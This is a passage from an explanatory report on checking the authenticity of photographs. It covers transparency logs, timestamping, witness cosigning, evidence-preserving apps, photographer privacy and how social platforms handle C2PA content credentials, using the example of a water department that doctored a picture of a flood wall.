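where h₅₆₇₈ is the hash at the top of the right half. In this case the proof is just h₅₆₇₈. Anybody who noted R₄ on Tuesday can redo the calculation and compare it with the new signed root. If the operator had swapped the department's entry in the meantime, the left half would no longer hash to R₄ and the check would fail. Trees of less convenient sizes need a few more hashes.

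Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, which would easily fit inside an image file.

### Pictures in a log

Suppose validators rejected any published picture that lacked proof of logging. The department would have to register every release, and part of the log might look like this invented example.

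| Entry | Time recorded by the log | Department's label | Date the department claims | Manifest hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,102 | 14 April, 16:31 | Flood wall, east side | 14 April | 3fa9 |
| 5,377 | 17 April, 10:04 | Flood wall, east side | 14 April | c07b |
| 8,960 | 22 June, 09:12 | Flood wall, inspection | 20 April | 81de |

Entry 5,377 shows a replacement (capability 5). The department put a new file on its website on the Friday, and both versions now have permanent entries. Both files would also have entries if the department gave one to an insurer and the other to a newspaper. Entry 8,960 shows backdating (capability 3), because a picture supposedly released in April first appears in the log after the wall failed in June. If the picture had only a timestamp, a viewer could have assumed that the department stamped an old release late. But if every release needs an entry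 to be accepted, the department has to explain the two-month gap. The picture might still be a genuine April photograph that the department held back.

The log would normally contain hashes, not pictures, so a reader could see that the department replaced something on 17 April, but only a person who had kept the first file could show the crack. Correcting a spelling mistake in the caption would produce the same kind of second entry as painting out the crack.

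The reader also has to recognise that two entries concern the same picture. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) general standard for such logs, the signer chooses the label that groups related entries. A department could therefore make the replacement look like a separate release by filing it as "Flood wall, view 2".

If the colleague paints out the crack before the first release, the log does not help. The altered picture gets entry 5,102 with the correct time, and the entry stays valid for as long as the log exists. The operator can't remove it, even if somebody later proves the alteration. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in software signing by adding a later entry that revokes the bad one.

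A website's owner can spot an unfamiliar certificate in a public log because it knows which ones it ordered. Nobody else has that knowledge, as a participant in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Is Let's Encrypt really secure?* pointed out, because the log does not show who requested a certificate. Pictures have no equivalent watcher, and the people who know whether the flood-wall picture is accurate work for the department. A resident with a photograph of the crack could challenge the entry, but only after coming across the published picture, because the hash in the log does not show what the picture depicts. A log of pictures could therefore work about as well as the web's logs for questions of timing and number, but much less well for checking whether a picture is accurate.

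### Split views

A log's operator can also cheat by keeping two trees, showing the insurer one that contains the original picture and the newspaper one that contains the replacement. Each would get an inclusion proof that checks correctly against the root it was shown. The insurer and the newspaper can detect this split view by comparing tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots are proof that something went wrong.

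Someone has to compare the tree heads. The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to do this by exchanging heads, but apparently no browser ever did, according to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023). Browsers have no ordinary way to find and contact each other. Services that download whole logs can compare heads much more easily.

These services have caught real cases. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which put the log permanently out of use. Four involved inconsistent tree heads, and he gives causes for three. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log. In 2017 the security company Venafi mishandled its recovery from an outage at Amazon's storage service. Its representative explained in the mailing-list thread *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*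 (2017) that it ran into a database inconsistency while hurrying to get its log back online. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to its live system, which ruined two logs.

None of these three mistakes seems to have hidden a certificate. But the operators had no particular reason to hide one, so their record is weak evidence of whether a log that the water department or its city government might run could be trusted. The usual safeguard is to have independent witnesses cosign each tree head.

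An outsider can detect a change as small as one bit in a log. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor computed the root from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, and the result did not match the signed root. One bit had flipped in the hash of one entry, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log without contradicting a root it had already signed, so the log had to close to new entries. Websites were unaffected because each certificate needs receipts from more than one log. Picture logs would need the same redundancy, or a fault like this could discredit genuine photographs.

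### Missing entries

The receipt in a web certificate is only a log's promise to publish the certificate. Issuers wanted certificates within seconds, and adding entries to a tree takes longer, so the designers let logs promise first and publish afterwards. Chrome allows up to 24 hours. Educated Guesswork explains that if a dishonest issuer and enough dishonest logs work together, a browser accepts a certificate that never appears in public, so the website's owner can't find it. With similar collusion over pictures, the department would hold a valid receipt for a release that no watcher could see.

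Ayer found six cases in which a log issued receipts but never added the entries. In March 2025, for example, an overloaded database caused a log run by the issuer DigiCert to lose entries, and the company recommended retiring the log (*DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025)). The known causes are again technical. But when DigiCert reported in May 2020 that an attacker might have obtained the signing key of another of its logs, O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome cannot distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour. Chrome's policy therefore requires receipts from several logs.

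Chrome also checks a small sample of the receipts it encounters against Google's own copy of the logs. This can reveal that a log broke its promise to publish a certificate, but only after the browser has accepted the certificate, and it makes Google the guarantor. Educated Guesswork concludes that the web has the complexity of a publicly verifiable system with the security of a plain countersignature. That criticism is fair for a browser making a connection, but it undervalues the logs as a record, because most certificates are published and anyone can search them.

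Ayer recommends that a log return no receipt until it has signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry. A picture log could adopt this rule from the start, since no existing system depends on faster receipts. The publisher could then embed an inclusion proof in the file, so the viewer's software would not have to ask the log about the picture. That query would show the log's operator what the viewer is looking at, which is one reason browsers do not request proofs. The wait might irritate a newsroom with breaking news. In the software-signing system that Fotiou and colleagues built, entries took about 12 minutes to appear.

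### Logs that nobody watches

Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian certificate issuer, issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's authorisation for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, where anybody could have found them, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after a discussion on Hacker News and a message to a public mailing list. Cloudflare had missed two reports sent through its own disclosure programme.

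Cloudflare runs logs and sells a service that alerts customers to wrongly issued certificates. It said that its own system failed to raise alerts for certificates that name an IP address, and that it had not switched alerts on for all its domains because there were too many to review by hand. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Still, a company with this much expertise overlooked a dozen entries for 18 months, so a local newspaper is unlikely to monitor a city's picture log closely.

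An interception of the messaging service jabber.ru came closer to deliberate abuse. Somebody obtained certificates for the service from Let's Encrypt and used them to intercept users' connections for at least 90 days and perhaps six months. According to the account quoted in *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, the victims noticed only when one of the certificates expired. They infer that a government compelled the hosting companies to set up the interception. The forum participant who discussed the limits of logging says that the certificates had been in public logs all along, but that the messaging programs probably did not check them.

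Software signing shows a similar gap. Sigstore is a free service that signs software and records each signature in a public log. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of how people use Sigstore, reports that participants hardly mentioned monitoring the log or having witnesses confirm it. The study considers this notable because the log's integrity depends on those activities.

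Fotiou and colleagues express the delay as a simple bound. If a monitor checks the log at intervals of T, misuse goes unnoticed for a time D, where

0 ≤ D ≤ T

They suggest that a company can wait before installing newly signed software, so that a monitor has time to object. Readers will not wait a day to look at a news photograph, so for pictures a log is mostly useful afterwards, in an investigation or a lawsuit. The bound also assumes that the monitor recognises misuse when it sees the entry, which is the harder part for a picture.

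### What exists for photographs and video

Before C2PA existed, England, Malvar and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) proposed in *AMP* that a publisher sign a manifest for each picture or video and register the manifest's hash, with a copyright notice, in a shared ledger. The ledger returns a signed receipt. A reader's browser finds the manifest, hashes it, and checks that the receipt contains the same hash and carries the ledger's signature.

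The team designed for a billion entries a day, or about 11,575 a second. In its tests, a group of seven computers in one region handled about 30,000 a second. After a year at a billion entries a day, the inclusion proof for one entry would be 39 hashes, or 1,248 bytes, so the size of the log is not an obstacle.

AMP assumes the publisher is honest. It was meant to let readers "rely on the reputation of the media producer" and to stop others from passing off altered material as the producer's. Members of a media consortium would govern the ledger and could vote on who may join and on changes to its code. The publishers would jointly supervise a record of their own conduct, though special hardware is meant to stop the computers' operators from tampering with it.

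The design also gives publishers the right to withdraw a manifest. When a publisher revokes one, the ledger keeps the original entry and adds a revocation entry, but the database that browsers search deletes the manifest. If the water department withdrew its first picture, an ordinary reader would no longer find the manifest. An investigator would still find a hash, a copyright notice and a revocation in the ledger, which is more than the department's website would show.

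According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), C2PA later drew on Project Origin, a joint BBC and Microsoft project, and on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative. Project Origin was meant to help publishers show readers that material came from them, so it too assumed the publisher was honest. C2PA kept the signed manifest, but its lists of accepted certificate issuers and timestamp authorities do not record what anyone has signed.

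No public log of C2PA records appears to be in use at any scale as of December 2026. A dishonest publisher can therefore sign as many versions of a picture as it likes without leaving a public trace. Apple keeps a public log for its photo system, but it lists server programs, not photographs.

The IETF's standard, SCITT, comes closest to the present problem. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a general log for signed statements about products. Cédric Fournet of Microsoft worked on both SCITT and AMP. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust* page, the IETF published the architecture as a proposed standard in June 2026, and a companion document on how programs should communicate with such logs was awaiting publication.

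SCITT does not assume that the signer is honest. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable", and they want to stop signers from destroying evidence that becomes inconvenient. They accept that a registered statement may be false, and that a signer may register only some of its statements. Their remedy for selective registration is to reject any statement without a receipt from a trusted log, as browsers do with certificates. The log's operator must also record its admission rules in the log, so that auditors can check whether it followed them.

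An operator whose receipt key has been stolen is allowed to roll the log back to a point before the theft and start again with a new key. This provision would need care if the operator were under suspicion. If the water department's city ran the log, it could falsely report a theft to remove awkward entries. Anyone who had kept an old receipt could show that an entry had disappeared, but might have to argue that the receipt was not forged.

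The standard is designed for any kind of signed statement, though its examples cover only software and it does not mention pictures. C2PA manifests already use the same signature format, which should make them easier to register. Validators would still have to require a receipt. They can't do so yet because there is no log to register pictures in, so every picture would fail.

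## Outside witnesses

If the city that runs the water department also runs the log of pictures, it can remove an awkward entry or show different versions of the log to different people, and readers will notice only if they compare what they received. An outside witness is a party independent of the signer that does some of this checking. Some witnesses confirm a time, some confirm the state of a log, and some keep the picture itself.

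### Witnesses to time

Timestamp authorities follow rules that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out as an internet standard, usually called RFC 3161. The department sends the authority h, the hash of its signed record. The authority checks that h has the right length, and the rules forbid it to examine h in any other way. It returns a signed token:

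T = Sign(w, [h, g, n])

Here w is a key that the authority uses only for timestamps, g is the time, and n is a serial number that the authority never reuses. The token does not identify who requested it.

The authority cannot tell whether the hash h came from a photograph, a payroll file or a string of random numbers. The date is still valid, because nobody can have the hash of a file that does not exist yet. Looking at the picture would not make the date more reliable, and it would require a newspaper to show its unpublished work to a stranger.

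But a witness that receives only hashes can't detect when one customer stamps two contradictory files. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who built a timestamping service, gives the example of a disputed chat, where someone who knew in advance that the conversation would matter could have written two conflicting logs and stamped both. The department could likewise stamp two pictures of the wall in April, one with the crack and one without. After the wall fails in June, it could publish whichever picture suits its defence, with a genuine April date.

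Tokens can also be too imprecise to put events in order. Unless one authority issued both tokens and guarantees their order, the times have to differ by more than the two margins of error combined. Stamps of 16:05:10 and 16:05:40, each accurate to 20 seconds, do not establish which file came first, because the 30-second gap is smaller than the combined margin of 40 seconds.

A thief who copies w can issue tokens with any date, so under the standard nobody can trust any token signed with a stolen key, even a genuine one. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that the customer get tokens from two authorities. The second remedy is better if the authority is under suspicion, since a dishonest authority could alter its own records. Even an honest authority can spoil evidence by carelessly retiring a key without giving a reason in the revocation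 notice, because software must then treat every token signed with that key as invalid. An insurer that keeps a signed picture should therefore get its own token from a second authority, especially since outsiders can replace the timestamp in a C2PA record.

### Anchoring a hash in Bitcoin

Todd's service, OpenTimestamps, replaces the authority with the public ledger of the Bitcoin currency. It works as follows.

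1. The user's software hashes the file, adds random bytes and hashes the result.
2. A server collects everything submitted within one second, builds a Merkle tree from it and passes the top hash to a "calendar" server.
3. The calendar server puts a hash that covers all these submissions into a Bitcoin transaction. The header of each Bitcoin block contains a time and a hash that depends on every transaction in the block.
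4. Some hours later, the user downloads the chain of hashes that leads from the file to the block header.

Anyone with a copy of the Bitcoin ledger can check the date by repeating the hashing and seeing whether it ends at the right header. The calendar server could lose data or go offline, but it can't produce a false proof. The proof depends on the server staying available until the user completes step 4, so the software uses two servers by default. The service is free, and its website computes the hash in the user's own browser, according to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*.

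The method gives up precision to avoid a central authority. Todd estimates that a block's time is accurate to within two or three hours in most cases, and almost certainly to within a day. That is enough to tell an April picture of the wall from a June one, but it could not have shown which of the two photographs of Nekima Levy Armstrong came first, because they appeared half an hour apart.

Todd also used the service on the Internet Archive, a library of web pages, books and recordings. He stamped all of its 750 million files so that not even the Archive could change one unnoticed, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. A file altered before the stamping would still have a valid stamp on its altered version. Stamping everything protects well against later changes, because a replaced file would lack the stamp that all the others have.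 A police force could stamp its whole video archive every night at very little cost.

### Witnesses to a log

A log witness receives a tree head, which is the log's signed summary of its entries, and a proof that the new tree extends the old one. It signs the head only if the proof agrees with every head it has signed before. It does not look at the entries. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post from the log developer community transparency.dev, gives the example of a device-software log whose witness could not tell whether an entry was legitimate. A witness to a picture log would likewise sign a head that covered the doctored flood-wall picture.

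*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed that witnesses sign a statement before anyone accepts it. The viewer's software rejects any statement with too few cosignatures. It can check them offline, which matters if the suspect controls the viewer's internet connection. The paper describes a cosigned statement as one that the witnesses have "seen, and not immediately found erroneous". Witnesses can compare a stated time with their own clocks and check that no one has rewritten the log's history, but they can't catch most false statements.

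The CoSi protocol combines many signatures into one. Each witness i has a secret number xᵢ and publishes Xᵢ = G^xᵢ, where G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly compute xᵢ from Xᵢ. To sign a statement S, such as a new tree head, the participants go through four phases.

1. Announcement: the log's operator starts a round, and the message passes down a tree of witnesses, each of which forwards it to a few others.
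2. Commitment: each witness picks a fresh secret vᵢ and computes Vᵢ = G^vᵢ. These values travel back up the tree, and the witnesses multiply them together on the way, so the operator receives a single product V.
3. Challenge: the operator computes c = H(V ‖ S) and sends c and S down the tree.
4. Response: each witness that accepts S returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the witnesses add these up on the way to get r.

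The joint signature is the pair (c, r). A viewer multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X and checks that

c = H(G^r · X^c ‖ S)

The check succeeds because the terms with the secret keys cancel, leaving V. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them, and the viewer omits their keys from X. When nearly all witnesses are online, the signature is less than 100 bytes.

Syta and colleagues ran CoSi with up to 33,825 witnesses. With 8,192, a round took slightly over 2 seconds on average and never more than 3, while collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The test measured the protocol's speed on 32 physical machines, each simulating up to 1,058 witnesses, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds between any two witnesses. Finding 8,000 independent organisations willing to take part is a separate problem, and probably much harder than the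 programming. Adding CoSi to the software of a certificate log took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

### Why seven out of ten

A picture log would more likely have ten witnesses than thousands, and could simply attach their signatures one by one. Suppose a viewer's software requires seven of the ten. The city wants to show the insurer a log with the cracked wall and the newspaper a log with the sound one, so each version needs seven cosignatures. That makes 14 signatures from ten witnesses, and at least four witnesses must have signed both versions:

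7 + 7 − 10 = 4

An honest witness refuses to sign a second version that conflicts with the first. To get a conflicting version accepted, the city therefore needs four dishonest witnesses or the signing keys of four witnesses. The number depends on how many signatures the software requires.

| Signatures required, out of 10 | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Witnesses that can be offline |
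|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the software requires only five of the ten signatures, the city can show one version to half the witnesses and another to the rest, and get both signed without any witness misbehaving. If it requires all ten, one broken computer stops the department from publishing. If it requires seven, three faulty witnesses can neither get two versions accepted nor block a release. Syta and colleagues give the general rule that a log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses to withstand f faulty ones, and the viewer must require 2f + 1 signatures.

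Practice is looser than this. In a 2025 exchange on the mailing list for Sigsum, a public log for software signatures, one user who required signatures from three of five witnesses asked whether to require all five. The reply was that a single offline device would then hold up the next release. But two groups of three may share only one witness, so a single dishonest witness could be enough to create a split view.

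The calculation also assumes that someone other than the suspect chose the witnesses. In CoSi the signing authority draws up the list, so the water department could fill it with friends. Opening the list to everyone doesn't help, since the department could then enrol as many fake witnesses as it liked. The makers of the software that checks pictures would have to choose the witnesses, as browser makers choose certificate logs.

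### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Sigsum built witnessing into its log from the start and calls its method a variant of witness cosigning. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, describes the project's first ready-made rule for ordinary users, which names two logs and three witnesses. Three companies with the same parent company run the witnesses. Rudberg acknowledges this as a weakness and expects later rules to add more independent witnesses.

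The network that transparency.dev describes is more widely spread. Its 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitness, were with custodians around the world. Anyone can inspect the hardware and software. But one team at Google, TrustFabric, operates all the devices, and the post therefore describes the network as a single "reputational unit". By spring 2026 Google was also running best-effort witnesses in its cloud for development and staging, and was still preparing one for production.

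Other witnesses depend on goodwill. IPng Networks, a small network operator, runs its witnesses as a courtesy to log developers. The certificate-log operator Geomys runs a staging witness on the same machine as its production logs, and warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that the witness has decent odds of running into bugs. A court could not yet rely on most of these witnesses.

A draft standard for website certificates, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), builds logging into the certificate. The issuer logs everything it signs, and a certificate is incomplete until other parties check the log and add cosignatures. Some of these parties also keep a full copy of the log, called a mirror, which would still contain an entry the issuer had deleted. Chrome plans to publish a list of the cosigners it recognises and expects certificate issuers, at least initially, to run mirrors for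 one another. Its test programme already requires participants to contribute a mirror. As competitors, issuers have some reason to watch each other closely, but they also share an interest in not making trouble for their industry.

No comparable pressure exists for pictures.

### Holders of the original

A hash is useless if the only copy of the file is gone. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, according to WITNESS's *The truth cannot be erased* (2026). It also found that Myanmar had burned and bulldozed the sites of its crimes, despite a 2020 order to preserve the evidence. Such an order protects only what its recipient chooses to keep. The alternative is to give the original to someone the suspect cannot reach.

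The International Bar Association, a body of lawyers and law societies, set up eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2015 to act as an outside witness. The project's phone app hashes each photograph, video or sound recording at the moment of capture. When the user uploads the file, the system hashes it again to check that the hashes match. The legal publisher LexisNexis stores the encrypted file on its servers, and the system records who opens it and when. Because the project holds the full file, it can later testify that its copy is the one that arrived, and report the time and place that the app recorded. It can't know whether someone staged the scene or what the photographer chose not to upload.

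Users in Ukraine had submitted more than 55,000 items to eyeWitness to Atrocities by May 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness*. The total collection reached 100,000 items in late October 2026 (International Bar Association, *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*).

A court first admitted the app's footage in 2018, in a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo that TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* calls the Kamananga case. The footage showed lawyers visiting a mass grave. The court convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity. *Mass atrocities?*, an article on the news site JusticeInfo, cautions that nobody could say how much the footage had contributed without the full written judgment.

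Four Ukrainian cases have used it since. Three were claims in Kharkiv's commercial court for damage to non-residential property. In the fourth, a business challenged a tax decision because a bombing had destroyed its office and financial records, delaying its tax return. That case is closest to the present problem, since a private party used the footage against a public authority, but the dispute did not concern a doctored picture. No court appears to have used the app's footage to expose an official forgery.

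The association's president said the app provides "evidence that cannot be altered or challenged". The claim that it cannot be altered is fair for what happens after capture, provided that the phone was sound. The app runs on Android, where Buchanan showed in August 2026 that an attacker who controls the operating system could get false pictures signed, and a hash computed on such a phone deserves the same caution. The claim that it cannot be challenged is too strong, because an opponent can always dispute what a genuine picture shows.

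ProofMode, a free app from the Guardian Project, saves a hash, sensor readings and a signature alongside each picture, and leaves the user to keep the files and decide who gets copies. Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford University and the University of Southern California, focuses more on what happens after capture. It registers hashes on public ledgers and spreads copies among independent stores. In June 2022, Starling Lab and the company Hala Systems sent the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court a file on attacks on schools in Kharkiv, though this does not mean a court has admitted the file as evidence.

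### The Carter Center's trial in Venezuela

The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, tested two capture apps during its 2024 mission in Venezuela. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions* includes an account by Ingo Boltz, who supported the mission. The observers were the outside witnesses, and the Venezuelan authorities were the institution that might dispute their pictures.

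The Center rejected tools that sign pictures after capture. Boltz reasons that people who distrust the Center will also distrust its signature, and people who trust the Center don't need one. This is almost right, but a later signature still helps people who trust the Center confirm that a picture came from it.

Observers often reverted to the phone's ordinary camera, especially when time was short, because an app that signed pictures at capture could take too long to wake from sleep. Some apps needed an internet connection or cut long videos short. Sending a picture to headquarters through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal removed the C2PA record, whereas cloud uploads and email attachments usually preserved it. Neither app could sign with the Carter Center's own certificate, so the signature showed which app had taken the picture but not that one of the Center's observers had used it.

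Boltz recommends storage that only the mission can open. This protects observers and the people in their pictures, but if the Center's own honesty were in question, nobody outside it would have the originals. Depositing a hash of each file with a timestamp authority would partly fix that without showing anyone the pictures.

### Second recordings

Some of the most useful witnesses never planned to be witnesses. Levy Armstrong's husband recorded a video that contradicted the White House picture without any cryptography. In May 2020, the Minneapolis police described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident" until a teenager's video of an officer kneeling on his neck spread overnight. In both cases, the institution had no control over the person who made the recording.

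A second recording can test whether the scene looked the way the institution's picture shows it, which a witness to a time or a log cannot do. A resident who photographed the flood wall from the opposite bank on the same Tuesday would have captured the crack, and the department's signature on its own version would not refute that evidence. If the two pictures show the same shadow, puddle or passing barge, an examiner can also match their times without trusting either clock.

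But the resident's picture needs evidence of its own. The department can reply that the resident drew the crack in, and an unsigned file from a stranger may look weaker than a validly signed official one. A timestamp from that Tuesday would show that the resident had the picture before any dispute about the wall, though not that the crack was real. Several recordings from people who don't know each other are stronger evidence. This method depends on bystanders with phones, who are common at a street arrest but absent from a jail tier at midnight.

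### How witnesses lose their independence

The number of witnesses offers little assurance unless somebody has checked who owns them. Suppose one parent company owns four of the ten log witnesses. It can have all four sign both versions of the log, and the city needs only to get three of the six honest witnesses to sign one version and the remaining three to sign the other. Each version then has seven signatures. A shared supplier or data centre creates the same risk, because one fault or one intruder could affect all the witnesses that use it.

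Syta and colleagues suggest grouping witnesses by region and requiring enough signatures from enough regions. A city could then not get enough signatures from witnesses in its own country alone. The same precaution suits timestamps and stored originals, and it is the main defence against legal compulsion. A government can order a timestamp authority in its territory to sign a false time, or a storage company to hand over or delete footage. It has much less power over a foreign witness, although allied governments may cooperate. If a government ordered a witness to stop signing, the missing signatures would at least be visible.

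Syta and colleagues propose that a device accept a software update with few or no cosignatures if the device's owner installs it by hand. The manufacturer could then still issue updates if its witnesses failed or tried to extort it. For pictures, the same exception would help a dishonest signer, since the department could announce a technical problem with its witnesses on the day it released the altered file.

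Independent witnesses also need funding, and the obvious source is the institution they observe. A witness that depends on that institution's fees has a reason not to report problems. The alternatives so far are volunteers, large technology companies, and charities with corporate partners, as with eyeWitness and LexisNexis. Each arrangement works while its backers stay interested, but evidence in a criminal case may have to last for decades.

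No witness can help with a file that never reaches it. The Carter Center's observers lost some of their credentials by accident, because of slow apps, and a dishonest institution would not send the pictures it wanted to hide. A fixed schedule can make some omissions visible. If the department's camera on the flood wall had to send an outsider a hash every hour, the department would have to explain any missing hour, and it could not later swap a picture whose hash it had already sent. The employee's forty photographs follow no schedule, so the department could send only the one without the crack, and nobody outside would know to ask for the rest.

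## Obstacles to adoption

For most photographs there is no signed record to send to a witness, because the camera that took them cannot make one.

### Devices that can sign

No manufacturer or research group appears to publish the share of cameras and phones in use that can sign at capture. The main phones with the feature are Google's recent Pixels and, since September 2026, two iPhone models. These probably number in the tens of millions, out of several billion smartphones in use, so their share is likely to be a few per cent at most. The share of dedicated cameras that can sign is probably small too. The first consumer model, the Leica M11-P, appeared only in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and older cameras can't sign unless their makers add the function later.

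People who own a device that can sign pictures don't necessarily use the feature. Apple's mode is optional, and Sony and Canon charge for signing. Leica doesn't, but the M11-P cost more than $9,000 at launch. The Pixel 10 is the main exception, since its camera app signs pictures without a licence or a special mode.

In its harms assessment, C2PA warns that some companies may limit their signing tools to newer devices or operating systems, and that the tools will probably not run in pirated software. It concedes that such decisions may hinder credentials "where they are needed the most".

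### Photographers who need to stay anonymous

A signature that helps strangers trust a photo can also help a hostile government find the photographer. In the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon note that products built on the standard can automatically record precise locations and details about a picture's creator. C2PA wants creators to opt in and lets them redact some information, but Kaye and Dixon point out that a company's own implementation could override these protections. Users also disagree about identification, since some want their names permanently attached to their work to protect their rights, while others want to remain anonymous.

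C2PA acknowledges in its harms assessment that states might use its system for surveillance, "including via legislative approaches". A law requiring every photographer to use a traceable signature would be one example.

Gregory writes that he and his colleagues at WITNESS began building capture tools after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Those who filmed it needed to prove it was genuine without exposing themselves. He considers it an advantage that Apple's design doesn't need the phone's location.

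The cryptographer Christian Paquin, in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026), explains why leaving out a signer's name isn't enough to protect their privacy. Every C2PA signature comes with a certificate, which its issuer can always recognise. A photographer who reuses a certificate also links all the pictures she signs with it, so if she posts one under her own name, anyone can work out that she took the rest.

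Paquin compares four ways to protect her.

| Method | Can a viewer link her pictures? | Can the issuer recognise her certificate? | Does it work with the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate she makes herself and reuses | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes, but viewers must get the certificate separately |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
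| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Only the initial signing |

Google uses one-use certificates on the Pixel 10. With unlinkable signatures, an issuer signs a credential listing several facts about the photographer, such as her name and agency. For each picture, her software derives a fresh proof that reveals only the facts she selects. A news agency could then confirm that one of its photographers took a picture without being able to tell which one, so no government could force it to name her.

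The zero-knowledge method starts with an ordinary signature. Software then replaces the identifying parts of the certificate with a proof that the file is unchanged and that the certificate came from a trusted issuer and was valid when the software processed the file. Paquin has built prototypes of this method and of unlinkable signatures, but today's validators cannot read the resulting files.

Anonymity also helps a dishonest signer because, as with the Pixel's certificates, one forgery doesn't lead an investigator to the others. Paquin's zero-knowledge proof doesn't show that the certificate hasn't been revoked, and a validator can't look this up because the serial number is hidden. An institution has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a photographer in a war zone, so it would make sense to expect named certificates from public bodies but not from individuals.

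### Newsrooms

When a confidential source sends a newsroom a signed video, publishing the file intact may expose the source through the certificate or a device identifier. Removing the provenance record avoids exposing the source this way, but readers then lose the evidence that the video is genuine. Until validators accept anonymised records, careful editors will often remove the identifying ones, and dishonest publishers can claim to be protecting a source when they do the same.

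Every program between the camera and the web page also has to preserve the provenance manifest. If one program re-encodes the picture and ignores the manifest, the manifest is lost. The Carter Center's observers found that a messaging app can lose it before the picture reaches the office. AFP's trial of a video system that would preserve credentials isn't due until 2027.

Provenance is harder still to establish for archives, because most of their pictures predate signing. Young and colleagues note that a publisher can add provenance to existing media later, using its own statements about the picture's history. A newspaper that signs a 1990 photograph in 2026 can prove that it held the file in 2026, but readers must trust the newspaper about the 1990 date. Without an outside timestamp, even the proof for 2026 may fail once the certificate expires.

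Since version 2.0 of the standard, a signing tool has needed a certificate from a listed issuer, and C2PA admits that this may be a barrier for small organisations and individuals who want to sign their own work. A local newspaper may therefore find signing harder than the city does, even though it may be the publisher most likely to contradict the water department.

### What social media platforms do with the record

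In October 2025 the Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms. The newspaper's article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that none of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and its notice was in a description that viewers had to open. The notice called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI.

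Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test that month. Its staff published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the work on C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

Two tests in 2026 had better results. In March, Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis posted more than 200 AI images and videos (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 resulting posts (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

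| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Posts labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the files came from different AI tools and the September sample was small. Still, Instagram's rise is too large to be chance alone. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that in March, Instagram seemed to read an older kind of metadata but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. OpenAI and Google wrote their records in different versions of the C2PA format, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's.

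A platform can label a picture as AI-made without passing on its provenance record. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, the platforms had removed most of the original signals. The signals that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for, such as the SynthID watermark. TikTok consistently added a new record of its own label, and YouTube left C2PA data in some files. So a viewer may learn that a platform considers a picture AI-made, but usually can't inspect the evidence and has to trust the platform as well as the signer.

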